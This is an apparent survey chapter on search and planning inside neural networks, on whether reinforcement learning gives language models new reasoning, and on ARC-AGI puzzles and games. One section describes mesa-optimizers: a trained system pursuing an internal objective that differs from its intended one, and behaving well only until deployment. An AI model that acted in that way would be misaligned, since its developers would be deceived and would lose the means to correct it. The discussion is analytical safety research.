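To check this account, the researchers removed the long-term memory of the 59 channels they had identified as holding the plan. The proportion of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent when they did the same to the other 37 channels. They also made the connections that extend a route 1.4 times as strong. The network, trained on boards 10 squares wide, could then solve a level 40 squares wide.

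Whether this counts as search depends on the definition. The network generates pieces of routes and changes them until they meet, which fits Newell and Simon's broad description. The 2024 definition requires evaluating whole plans and picking the best, which the network doesn't clearly do. The process also fits the construction account, because the network keeps extending and repairing one plan, much as the Just-in-Time model repairs its picture of a maze. Once we know the four steps, neither label adds much to our understanding of how the network solves a level.

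However, the network's designers supplied the problem space. They gave the network memory in the shape of the board and made it apply the same operations to every square. Within that grid, the network learned what to record and how to combine what it recorded.

### When a trained system has its own objective

AI safety researchers care about internal search because it could make a system competently pursue the wrong goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Training is an optimizer, since it searches for parameters that perform well. If it produces a network that is also an optimizer, the paper calls that network a *mesa-optimizer*. The network's internal objective may differ from the one its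 developers trained it on.

Suppose every Sokoban level used in training had its targets along the right-hand wall. A network could score perfectly by searching for ways to get boxes to that wall. If the targets then moved to the left, it would skilfully push the boxes to the wrong side. Good results in training would not reveal the problem, because getting boxes to the targets and getting them to the wall take the same moves there. Hubinger and colleagues worry most about a system that understands it is in training and behaves well only until its developers deploy it.

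Neither game-playing network clearly meets this definition. The Sokoban studies found plans but no explicit score for comparing them. Leela has an output that predicts who will win, but its policy can choose a move that this output rates as worse. These findings make internal optimizers more plausible without showing that training has produced one. A network could also pursue the wrong goal through learned habits, without any search, so finding no search wouldn't prove that it was safe.

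John Wentworth argues that we should expect something more general than look-ahead for a single game. *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022) defines general-purpose search as a process that accepts any of a wide range of goals and returns a plan for achieving it. For example, someone planning a trip to the grocery store thinks first about the tightest constraint, perhaps a free hour in the calendar, and chooses the store later. Wentworth thinks many people wrongly imagine that general-purpose search must generate complete plans at random and discard the bad ones.

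This method depends on heuristics, and Wentworth argues that there are general ways to produce them, although heuristics can look too specialised to serve many goals. One way is to ignore most of the constraints, solve the easier problem that remains, and use its solution as a guide. In a maze without walls, the shortest path is a straight line, so the straight-line distance to the exit can guide a search through the real maze. A heuristic like this depends much more on the environment than on the goal, and works for many starting points and exits.

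He argues that training favours compact solutions. If a network needs fewer parameters to do a task, the rest can vary freely, so more settings will work and training is more likely to find one. A single search process that handles many problems could be more compact than a separate method for each. Search also breaks problems into smaller ones, so a process that can accept new goals can be reused on each part.

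In the comments on Wentworth's post, Ivan Vendrov objected that training favours small parameter values, which isn't the same as favouring short descriptions. He added that if most parameters were free to vary, researchers should be able to shrink a large language model to a tenth of its size or less, but at the time they could shrink one only to about half before performance fell sharply. Lucius Bushnaq replied that even half would be a lot, and that the two kinds of simplicity may be closely related. Vendrov was persuaded by the point about general ways to produce heuristics.

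Another commenter, Oliver Sourbut, thought the definition too broad because it might include a formula that solves a whole class of equations without considering alternatives. Leon Lang pointed out that "ignore some of the constraints" isn't a clear instruction unless the solver already represents the problem in a suitable way. Lang's objection is the most important one for the construction account. Someone looking at a blank mutilated chessboard could drop the rule that dominoes may not overlap, but that wouldn't suggest colouring the squares. Wentworth explains how to search a well-described problem efficiently, but not where the description comes from.

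The evidence from games supports only part of his prediction. Training produced look-ahead and planning that nobody had programmed. But Leela's look-ahead works better for some kinds of position than others, and the Sokoban network plans only how to move boxes to targets. Neither study showed a process that could be given an entirely different kind of goal.

### Systems built with an explanation

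Training produced these plans without an explanation of how they work, and researchers needed years to work out part of one. Alex Flint's *Search versus design* (2020) argues that two ways of engineering generally differ in whether they produce such explanations. In search, engineers specify what counts as success and let a process try many candidates. In design, they put parts together and regularly reorganise them into units that people can describe simply and accurately. For instance, a programmer can use a database by thinking of rows and tables, without knowing how it arranges them in memory.

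Flint uses "construction" to mean putting the parts together, a narrower sense than Schneider and colleagues give it. In his terms, search also constructs things but leaves out the reorganising, because a candidate can score well whether or not anyone understands it.

Flint illustrates the difference with a program that sorts whole numbers. Someone could train a neural network to do this and test it on a huge number of lists, but there would always be a longer list or a larger number they hadn't tried. If lives depended on every answer, they would want to take the network apart and understand each piece. With ordinary code written in understandable units, they could check the reasoning for all lists at once. Flint therefore proposes automating design, so that design can benefit from more computing power as search already does.

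The contrast is useful, but the game-playing networks suggest that it is overstated, because search can evidently produce parts that people can understand even when it isn't designed to. During training, Leela developed heads that follow the moves of particular pieces, and the Sokoban network developed channels for particular directions. Taufeeque and colleagues could label 75 of the 96 channels, and their explanation was accurate enough that they could use it to make the network solve a much larger level.

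Finding those parts afterwards still gives less reason for trust than designing them. The account of Leela's look-ahead was accurate but incomplete, and someone who relied on it would have wrongly expected the network to play the checkmates it had found.

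## Reinforcement learning in language models: new solutions or better-aimed sampling

AlphaZero began by playing at random, so its ability to choose good moves came entirely from training. A language model has already learned to predict an enormous amount of human text, including worked solutions, before its training in problem solving begins. If it then solves more problems, that training may have produced new solutions, or it may have made the model more likely to write solutions it could already write but seldom did.

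The usual form of this training is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model writes several attempts at a problem, and a program grades each one, for instance by comparing its final answer with the known answer or by running tests on code. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. In the search account's terms, people supply the goal test and the model generates the candidate solutions.

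A common method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), scores each attempt by taking its mark, subtracting the average for a group of attempts at the same problem, and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that such problems most need new ways of reasoning.

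### Counting attempts with pass@k

Researchers find out what a model can do at all by giving it many attempts at each problem. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is right, averaged over the problems in a test. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports this measure for Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. Codex solved 28.8 per cent of 164 programming problems with one attempt each and 70.2 per cent with 100.

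To estimate pass@k for one problem, they generated *n* attempts, counted the *c* correct ones and calculated

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the *n* attempts, and the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. With 2 correct answers in 100 attempts, pass@1 is 1 − 98/100 = 0.02. For 50 attempts, the fraction simplifies to (50 × 49)/(100 × 99), or about 0.25, so pass@50 is about 0.75. The more obvious formula, 1 − (1 − 0.02)⁵⁰, gives 0.64, and it underestimates pass@50 when averaged over many sets of attempts.

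### The curves that cross

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. For mathematics, they tested three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and one of Meta's Llama 3.1 on problems ranging from school arithmetic to competition questions. They also tested models on programming and on mathematical problems with pictures.

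Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the original models when given one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. In another training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

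An invented test with two problems, A and B, shows how both can happen at once:

| Model | Chance of solving A | Chance of solving B | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 1% | 25.5% | 96% |
| Trained | 95% | 0.01% | 47.5% | 51% |

The original model does better from the fifth attempt onward. A model uses the same parameters for both problems, so an adjustment that helps with A can make a rare solution to B even rarer.

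Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' abilities came from the original models and were limited by them. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the original model could also solve almost every problem that the trained model solved. For two of these problems, they found that the original model could predict the trained model's solutions about as well as the ones it tended to write itself, but two problems are too few to show much. A stronger comparison involved *distillation*, in which a model learns from solutions written by a better model. A distilled model stayed ahead of the original however many attempts both had.

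### How many attempts count as reach

Whether the original model could already solve a problem depends on how many attempts it gets. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that it normally gives every possible next token some probability, so it gives some probability to every finite text. With unlimited attempts, any such model can therefore reach every solution. Yue and colleagues accept that even random tokens would succeed with enough attempts, but reply that their original models needed only 128 or 1,024.

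That reply is reasonable, because the sampling budget matters a great deal. A model with a one-in-a-trillion chance of solving a problem on each attempt would need about 700 billion attempts for an even chance of solving it, which would take about 22,000 years at one attempt per second.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) shows that as *k* grows, pass@k approaches the share of problems a model has any chance of solving. It proposes Cover@τ instead, which counts the problems a model solves with at least a chosen probability, τ. In the invented test, only the trained model covers a problem at τ = 0.9. At τ = 0.005, the original model covers both problems and the trained model covers one. Which model is better depends on τ, and pass@k at a single value of *k* doesn't show this.

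Lucky guesses are another difficulty. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Random guessing would solve 0.1 per cent of the problems with one attempt each, 64 per cent with 1,024 and 99.97 per cent with 8,192. Language models don't guess every number equally often, but a model with more varied answers will be right by luck more often. Wu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made final answers less varied in every comparison they report, so some of the original models' lead at large *k* may come from luck.

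Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind rare correct answers. On AIME problems that a model got right less than 5 per cent of the time, the original model reasoned soundly at least once on five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model did so on four of six. A program is also much less likely to pass a full set of tests by luck, and the curves for programming were much the same. Luck therefore can't explain the whole pattern, though it makes very large values of *k* hard to interpret when answers are short.

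### Longer training

The training that Yue's group studied may have been too short. Liu, Diao and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems that the starting model fails even with many attempts. Such training often penalises a model for moving too far from a reference copy of itself. ProRL replaces the reference copy from time to time so that the model can keep changing.

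Wu and colleagues, including four of ProRL's authors, tested two of the released ProRL models, each with 1.5 billion parameters. They gave the models at least a thousand attempts at every question. Of 3,404 questions, the later model solved 48 that its starting model did not, but failed on 175 that its starting model solved. Only nine of the 48 were in mathematics.

On a difficult graph-colouring puzzle, an earlier ProRL model answered 96 per cent of questions correctly with one attempt, while the starting model answered 12 per cent. With 2,048 attempts, both reached 100 per cent. On three other kinds of puzzle, the ProRL model stayed ahead up to the largest number of attempts tried. On a puzzle about counting legs, it scored 28 per cent with one attempt and the starting model scored 4 per cent, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model was ahead, with 40 per cent to the ProRL model's 30.

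Some of these gains and losses must be due to chance. A model with a 0.2 per cent chance of solving a problem will fail 256 times in a row about 60 per cent of the time. If researchers tested it again without any training, it would have a 40 per cent chance of seeming to have learned something. But if the two models were equally able, chance would produce roughly as many gains as losses, so 48 gains against 175 losses suggests a real loss.

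Training for longer also stops helping at some point. *BroRL* (2025) reports that ProRL's performance levelled off after about 3,000 steps, and that raising the number of attempts per problem from 16 to 512 improved it further. This makes sense if training depends on rare successes. A solution with a 0.5 per cent chance on each attempt will turn up at least once in 16 attempts about 8 per cent of the time, and in 512 attempts about 92 per cent.

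### New skills from old ones

With ordinary mathematics problems, it is hard to know what a model has already learned from its pretraining text. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, avoided this problem by using 25 string functions with meaningless names. For example, func_16 reduces a run of identical characters to one, and func_15 puts the marks « and » around each character. Applying func_16 and then func_15 to "aab" gives «a»«b». The opposite order gives «a»«a»«b», because the marks separate the two a's before func_16 can merge them.

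The researchers first taught a Llama model what each function does. They then used reinforcement learning on problems that showed only the functions' names, training one copy on single functions and another on both single functions and pairs. The tests used functions that were absent from both copies' reinforcement learning.

The copy that practised only single functions solved less than 25 per cent of pairs and almost no problems with three functions. The copy that also practised pairs solved about 30 per cent of problems with three functions and 15 per cent with four, although it had never practised either. A model trained instead to imitate its own correct solutions to pairs never solved more than 2.6 per cent of problems with three functions.

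More attempts did not help the original model catch up on the harder problems. On problems with five functions, the copy that had practised pairs led by 4 percentage points at one attempt and by about 25 at 1,024. Yuan and colleagues call this clear evidence of a new skill, and suggest that earlier studies missed such gains because their models could already solve most of the test problems.

The widening gap alone doesn't prove this. Suppose training raised the probability of a solution from one in a million to one in a thousand. The trained model's lead would grow from 0.1 percentage points with one attempt to about 64 points with 1,024, even though training had only made an existing solution more likely. The models' mistakes are better evidence. On problems with three functions, more than half of the original model's answers ignored that the functions were combined. After practice on pairs,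 that mistake disappeared, and the most common remaining error was getting a single function wrong.

The skill also carried over to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Practice on string functions roughly doubled the model's success with three numbers, from about 17 to 35 per cent, but only if it had already learned the basics of Countdown. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models trained on Countdown itself learned to handle more numbers and new shapes of expression, but still struggled with some lopsided shapes.

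Other results suggest that models don't learn to combine skills so easily. *OMEGA* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills mostly failed to help models use them together, which matches the result for single string functions. *Select and Improve* (2026) conflicts more directly with the findings of Yuan's group. Its models could progress from combining two parts to combining three, four or five, but only if they had seen some two-part examples before reinforcement learning began. Without those examples they made no progress, even though they had the separate skills. Yuan's model, Llama, was presumably trained on a lot of code with nested functions, so it may have seen such examples too.

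### Building shortcuts in an invented language

To remove this doubt, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe trained a small model from scratch on an invented language (*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, 2026). The language has 20 letters and rules that replace a letter with a longer string or shrink the string back. For example, if "ae" shrinks to "c" and "bc" shrinks to "a", then "bae" shrinks to "a" in two steps. They first trained the model only on single steps. In reinforcement learning, it had to shrink a whole word to a given letter within 256 tokens.

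The harder problems needed more single steps than would fit, so a model could solve them only with shortcuts, such as going straight from "bae" to "a". On the two hardest levels, the original model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts, while the trained model could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts. Because the researchers knew every rule, they could check which shortcuts were valid. Valid shortcuts became more common than single steps about 12,500 rounds into training, and the model increasingly reused the ones it had already found.

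Abdulsalam and colleagues call this process chunking, the term Soar's designers used for storing the result of several steps as a single rule. The shortcuts appeared reliably only when the model's earlier training had contained long runs of shrinking steps. The same proportion of shrinking steps scattered among other steps was not enough.

Something similar happened when Qwen3-4B, a general language model, was trained to simplify logical circuits. It learned to replace "X or (Y xor Y)" with X, which is valid because "Y xor Y" is always false. No one had demonstrated this shortcut, and none of the training problems required it, but the model used it correctly in seven of the nine test circuits where it applied.

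The 256-token limit leaves no room to write out every step of a solution, so the original model's score of zero shows that it lacked the necessary shortcuts. With a higher limit, it might have solved some of the same problems step by step.

### Where the question stands

In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) measured how much token limits matter for 20 released models that reason at length before answering. Yang split each improvement in pass@1 into three parts: finishing before the token limit more often, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts. The third part is a net figure, which subtracts the starting model's successes on problems that the trained model got wrong in all eight attempts.

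When the limit was 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, finishing within it accounted for 82 per cent of the change. When the models had enough tokens to finish, most of the gain came from answering correctly more often. Newly solved problems added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang checked 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, and 3.5 per cent of these successes held up. The starting models had already learned from stronger models' solutions, which may have left less for reinforcement learning to add.

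Other work finds more turnover in the problems a model can solve. According to *Flat-RLVR* (2026), a model trained with GRPO lost 6.3 per cent of the problems the original could solve and gained 5.4 per cent. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that some problems with no success in 256 attempts became solvable during training, but that losses on other problems increasingly offset these gains. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports the most striking gains, on families of artificial programming problems that the original models failed at every attempt. After a long period with almost no reward, the trained models abruptly became nearly perfect at them.

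As of late 2026, the best-supported view is that standard training mostly makes models more reliable on problems they could already solve with many attempts. It can also build useful procedures that the original model would almost never produce, but the clearest evidence for this comes from artificial tasks. Yue's group and Yang studied models with up to 32 billion parameters, so their findings may not hold for the more powerful systems that have since proved open conjectures in mathematics.

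The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a solution has 30 steps, and the original model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the solution about once in a billion attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 95 per cent, it will succeed about once in five. The solution is new for practical purposes, although the original model could already produce every step. Yang found some direct support for this explanation. Nine in ten of the new steps that a person confirmed in trained models' solutions also appeared in the starting models' attempts.

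One can compare these familiar steps to operators, and the solutions that could be built from them to the closure of those operators. On this interpretation, combining known steps would be Dietterich's symbol-level learning, which only saves time. The comparison is loose because a language model gives some probability to every text, true or false.

The search account explains the crossing curves well, since concentrating attempts on some solutions leaves fewer for others. The shortcuts in the invented language look more like construction from remembered parts, but the model found them by generating attempts and keeping what worked, so in this case it constructed them by searching.

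People can also help a model learn a task at which it never succeeds at first. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to produce a particular film quotation. When only the exact words earned a reward, a model that already produced them about 3.5 per cent of the time learned the task, but one that did so about 0.5 per cent of the time did not. They also rewarded attempts for being close to the quotation, and for one AIME problem they gave credit for each of five parts of the solution. They conclude that such rewards can teach a model behaviour it almost never showed before. That seems right, but the researchers had to know the answer to write these rewards, so they could not do the same for an unsolved problem.

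## ARC-AGI: puzzles and games whose rules must be found out

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet began ARC-AGI, a series of tests in which the solver must work out rules nobody has told it. The test makers know the answers, so they can study how the solver copes.

Chollet explained his reasoning in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which argues that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence because developers can produce it with built-in knowledge or enormous amounts of practice. Deep Blue's designers gave it thousands of features for evaluating chess positions, and AlphaZero played millions of games against itself. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge, the amount of experience it had, and how far the new tasks differ from that experience. By this definition, if two systems reach the same level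 at an unfamiliar game, the one that needed less knowledge and practice is more intelligent.

Comparing systems this way requires some control over what they already know. ARC-AGI relies only on "core knowledge", such as counting, simple geometry and the idea that objects persist. Children typically have this knowledge before age four, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

### A puzzle with three bars

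*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes the original format. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, with an input and an output in each pair. The grids have up to 30 by 30 cells and use ten colours. The solver has to infer the rule that turns inputs into outputs and apply it to a new input.

Here is an invented puzzle on a grid of 5 by 5 cells. Every input has three blue bars standing on the bottom row.

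| | Heights of the bars, left to right | What turns red in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 1, 3, 2 | The middle bar |
| Example 2 | 2, 1, 4 | The right-hand bar |
| Test | 3, 5, 1 | ? |

Most people would probably say that the tallest bar turns red, so the answer is the middle bar. But the rule "every bar at least three cells high turns red" also fits both examples, and it would turn the left-hand bar red too. As with the letter sequence A, B, C, D, BA, BB, the examples alone don't determine the answer, so the puzzle works only if solvers tend to find the same rule natural.

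### Four ways to solve the puzzles

With ten colours, there are 10²⁵ ways to fill a 5 by 5 grid, so guessing the output is hopeless. A program can instead search for a rule. Suppose its library has six ways to select bars (tallest, shortest, leftmost, middle, rightmost and all) and nine colours to paint them. That makes 54 possible rules, and only "select the tallest and paint it red" fits both examples. Without "tallest", 45 rules remain and none works. Whoever writes the library decides what kinds of rule the program can test, and this library can't express the rival rule about bars three cells high.

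The winner of the first ARC-AGI competition, in 2020, searched a library of hand-written instructions like these and solved about 20 per cent of the private test puzzles. Most solvers took the same approach for the next three years. A larger library covers more puzzles but is slower to search. With 100 instructions, there are ten billion possible five-step programs.

A language model can propose programs in an ordinary programming language, which removes the need for a special library. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes a system by the company Poetiq in which a model writes code for each puzzle. The system runs the code, checks the result, fixes errors and combines several independent attempts. *ARC Prize 2025* calls this kind of cycle a "refinement loop". A similar system, SOAR (unrelated to Newell's Soar), also trains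 its language model on the programs it finds. ARC Prize reports that SOAR solved up to 52 per cent of the original puzzles.

Other systems predict the output grid directly, without writing down a rule. They use a neural network, which they first train briefly on the puzzle itself. Typically, the software hides the output of one example, trains the network to predict it from the others, and repeats this with rotated and recoloured copies. This *test-time training* reached 53.5 per cent on the private puzzles in 2024.

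In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. The network learned from about a thousand puzzles at once, including the visible parts of the test puzzles, with a separate set of learned numbers for each puzzle. Those numbers are the closest thing the network has to a statement of the rule. CompressARC trains on a single puzzle with no other data. It solved 20 to 34 per cent of the original puzzles.

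Small recursive networks revise an answer many times. The Tiny Recursive Model, which has about 7 million parameters, keeps a draft of the output and a separate internal state, and updates both by applying the same network repeatedly. It solved about 45 per cent of the original ARC-AGI puzzles.

| Method | What is searched | Who supplied the building blocks | What is new for each puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
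| Library of small programs | Combinations of instructions | People, who wrote the library | A short program |
| Language model that writes code | Programs the model considers likely | People, through the programming language and the code in the training text | A program, often repaired several times |
| Direct prediction | Network parameters, adjusted step by step | Designers of the network and makers of the training puzzles | Adjusted parameters |
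| Small recursive network | No explicit set of candidates; it revises one draft | Designers and training puzzles, as above | An internal state and a series of drafts |

In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (2024), Wen-Ding Li and colleagues trained networks of the same design on the same problems, some to write a program and others to predict the output grid directly. The two kinds of network solved different puzzles. Writing programs worked better when a puzzle needed exact calculation or combined several ideas, while direct prediction worked better when the rule depended on a looser visual impression. Combining the two methods came close to human performance.

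This is unusually clean evidence that the form of the answer affects which problems a system can solve. Case and Danger similarly report, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, that combining two methods worked better than using either alone. Their program search, which uses no neural network, solved 13.33 per cent of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a harder version from 2025, for a small fraction of a cent each. Combined with the neural system that won the 2025 competition, it reached 31.53 per cent on the competition's leaderboard.

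### High scores and a great deal of practice

ARC-AGI-2 puzzles often require several rules in sequence. People take about 300 seconds on average to solve one, compared with 30 seconds for the original puzzles. In December 2025, ARC Prize listed Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6 per cent for $2.20 a puzzle, and a Poetiq system built on Gemini 3 Pro at 54 per cent for $30. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 95.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 98.5 per cent on the original version. Competition entries must run offline on limited hardware, yet *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a winning score of 91.25 per cent, up from 24.03 per cent the year before.

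By Chollet's definition, these scores indicate less intelligence if the systems needed a lot of practice. Developers can have a model invent puzzles of the same kind, solve them, verify the solutions and learn from the successful reasoning, a form of training with checkable rewards. The foundation believes something like this happened, intentionally or not. It noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" while solving a puzzle. Those are the colours ARC-AGI assigns to these numbers, but the prompt gave only the numbers and didn't mention ARC-AGI.

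The remark is strong evidence that the model had seen ARC-AGI material in training. It is weaker evidence about the score, since the rules of the private puzzles were still new to the model. Vakde's network, which had much less practice, solved 44 per cent of the original puzzles but only 7 per cent of ARC-AGI-2. By late 2026, a network with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, had reached 35.69 per cent on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard, so the gap is shrinking.

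### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours and can use some of five keys, an undo key and a click on any cell. Nothing happens until the player acts. Nobody explains what the keys do, what the shapes represent or how to win.

In Newell and Simon's account, a problem comes with operators and a goal test. In these games, the player knows only which buttons exist, and has to discover what they do and what the goal is. The games therefore test this discovery step, which the search account left open, although their designers fixed the grid, the buttons and a definite way to win.

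The designers also tried to make random search useless. They mapped the states that a player could reach in each level and estimated how often random moves would win. They allowed at most one win in 10,000 attempts, except in opening levels, which serve as tutorials and could be easier. In one of these, random play wins once in 355 attempts.

The score depends on how many actions the player takes. For each level, let *h* be the number of actions taken by a middle-ranking person among those who finished it, and *a* the number taken by the AI system. The level's score is

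S = min(1.15, h/a)²

An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, with level 5 worth five times as much as level 1. Suppose *h* is 10 on every level of a five-level game:

| Level | Actions taken | Level score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.0625 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 5 | Not finished | 0 | 5 | 0 |

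The contributions add up to 2.5 out of 15, so the system scores about 17 per cent despite finishing four of the five levels. A low score can therefore mean that a system didn't understand a game or that it took a long time to understand it.

The foundation tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only games in which at least two of them finished every level. It says people can solve 100 per cent of the games in the sense that someone solved each one, though many individual attempts failed. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimated from the game records that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public games.

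The best AI models at first scored less than 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* is based on 160 replays of two models that scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent. One common failure was "True Local Effect, False World Model", in which a model correctly noticed what an action did but misunderstood how the game as a whole worked.

### Writing the rules as a program

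One remedy is to have the system write an explicit *world model* in the form of a program that predicts the result of each action. The system can check the program against everything that has happened so far and try out moves in it without using up any in the game.

A game might have a white square that moves three cells right each time the player presses a certain key. The first program adds 3 to the square's position whenever the key is pressed. On the fourth press, the square stays where it is, next to a grey cell. The program now needs changing, but there are at least two possible explanations. Grey cells might block the square, or the square might be able to move only three times. Moving the square away from the grey cell and pressing the key again would test which explanation is right. This is useful as an experiment even if it brings the square no closer to any goal.

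This approach is older than ARC-AGI-3. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis et al., 2021) describes a program, EMPA, that represented a game as kinds of object with typical ways of moving, and events that follow when objects of two kinds touch. EMPA looked for the set of rules that best explained its observations, then planned by simulating the game. On 90 games in the style of early Atari titles, it learned about as efficiently as people did. It had to find the rules of each game, but its designers had supplied the language for expressing them.

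*WorldCoder* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) replaced this special language with ordinary code written by a language model. It also proposed a way to explore before the system has found a reward. The system looks for a program that fits its experience and in which some plan would earn a reward, then tries that plan. If the plan fails, the failure rules out that program and gives the system something to learn from.

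A single long program is hard to repair, so Piriyakulkij and colleagues divided the world model into many small ones in *PoE-World* (2025). Each small program predicts one aspect of the game, and the system multiplies their probabilities, giving more weight to programs that have predicted well. Suppose one program gives a ball a 90 per cent chance of moving right and a 10 per cent chance of staying put, while another, which models walls, gives 1 and 99 per cent for the same outcomes. With equal weights, the products are 0.009 and 0.099, so the combined model gives the ball about a 92 per cent chance of staying put. The method produced working models of the Atari games Pong and Montezuma's Revenge from little experience.

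Zeng, Wang and colleagues applied the idea to ARC-AGI-3 in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. A *harness* is the software around a model that passes it information, runs its commands and manages its memory. Their harness, Schema, first has the model decide which parts of the picture are objects and which of their properties matter. The model then writes a program that describes how those properties change, tests it against the record of play, and uses it to plan.

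With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35 per cent on the 25 public games, compared with 13.33 per cent in ARC Prize's ordinary setup. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 together reached 98.98 per cent. Schema didn't change the models' parameters, so the improvement came from how it used the models. The scores are somewhat inflated, because the researchers reran any game that scored below 80 with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result.

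The public games also show harness designers what kinds of rule to expect. In the foundation's tests, a harness that researchers had built around three of the games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another game. Good results on hidden games are therefore more informative. Tufa Labs won the 2026 competition on such games with 72.56 per cent. ARC Prize describes an earlier entry by the same team, in which a small open language model played by writing and running code.

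*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another competition system, which scored 75.56 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 public leaderboard. The system uses short runs of actions to test guesses about a game, and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices rather than to any single component.

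### The scores of late 2026

The largest commercial models no longer need a harness that tells them to write programs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7 per cent on hidden games in the standard harness, where the model keeps only the notes it writes. The score was 99.9 per cent in OpenAI's adapter, which preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

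| Model | Standard harness | Best listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

GPT-6 Astra's run in the standard harness cost $26,098, or about $475 for each of the 55 games, while the better run in the adapter cost $18,817, or about $342 a game. Although the AI system is efficient in its actions, it still costs much more than the human testers, whom ARC Prize paid about $13 for each game they tried plus $5 for each one they finished.

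GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels when run in the adapter at its highest reasoning setting. The baseline includes only people who finished the level. ARC Prize found that once a leading model had worked out a game's mechanics, it generally played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even when they won.

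### More search or a better model of the game?

More search within the game can't explain these results. The two best entries in a 2025 trial competition tried as many actions as possible in the hope of finding a winning combination. They scored 12.58 and 6.71 per cent on hidden games. The scoring formula penalises this approach, because taking ten times as many actions as a person earns only 1 per cent for a level.

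However, the formula doesn't count actions that a system only simulates. A planner that tests a million sequences inside its own program scores the same as one that finds the right sequence immediately, if both then play the same moves. In a separate test, GPT-6 Astra had access to a code interpreter and built a set of tools for each game. In a maze game with guards, it wrote a route finder, then added rules for combat and a model of the moving patrols. It also wrote a script to compare its predictions with what happened. GPT-6 Astra constructed a world model and searched inside it, and it's impossible to tell from the final score how much each step contributed.

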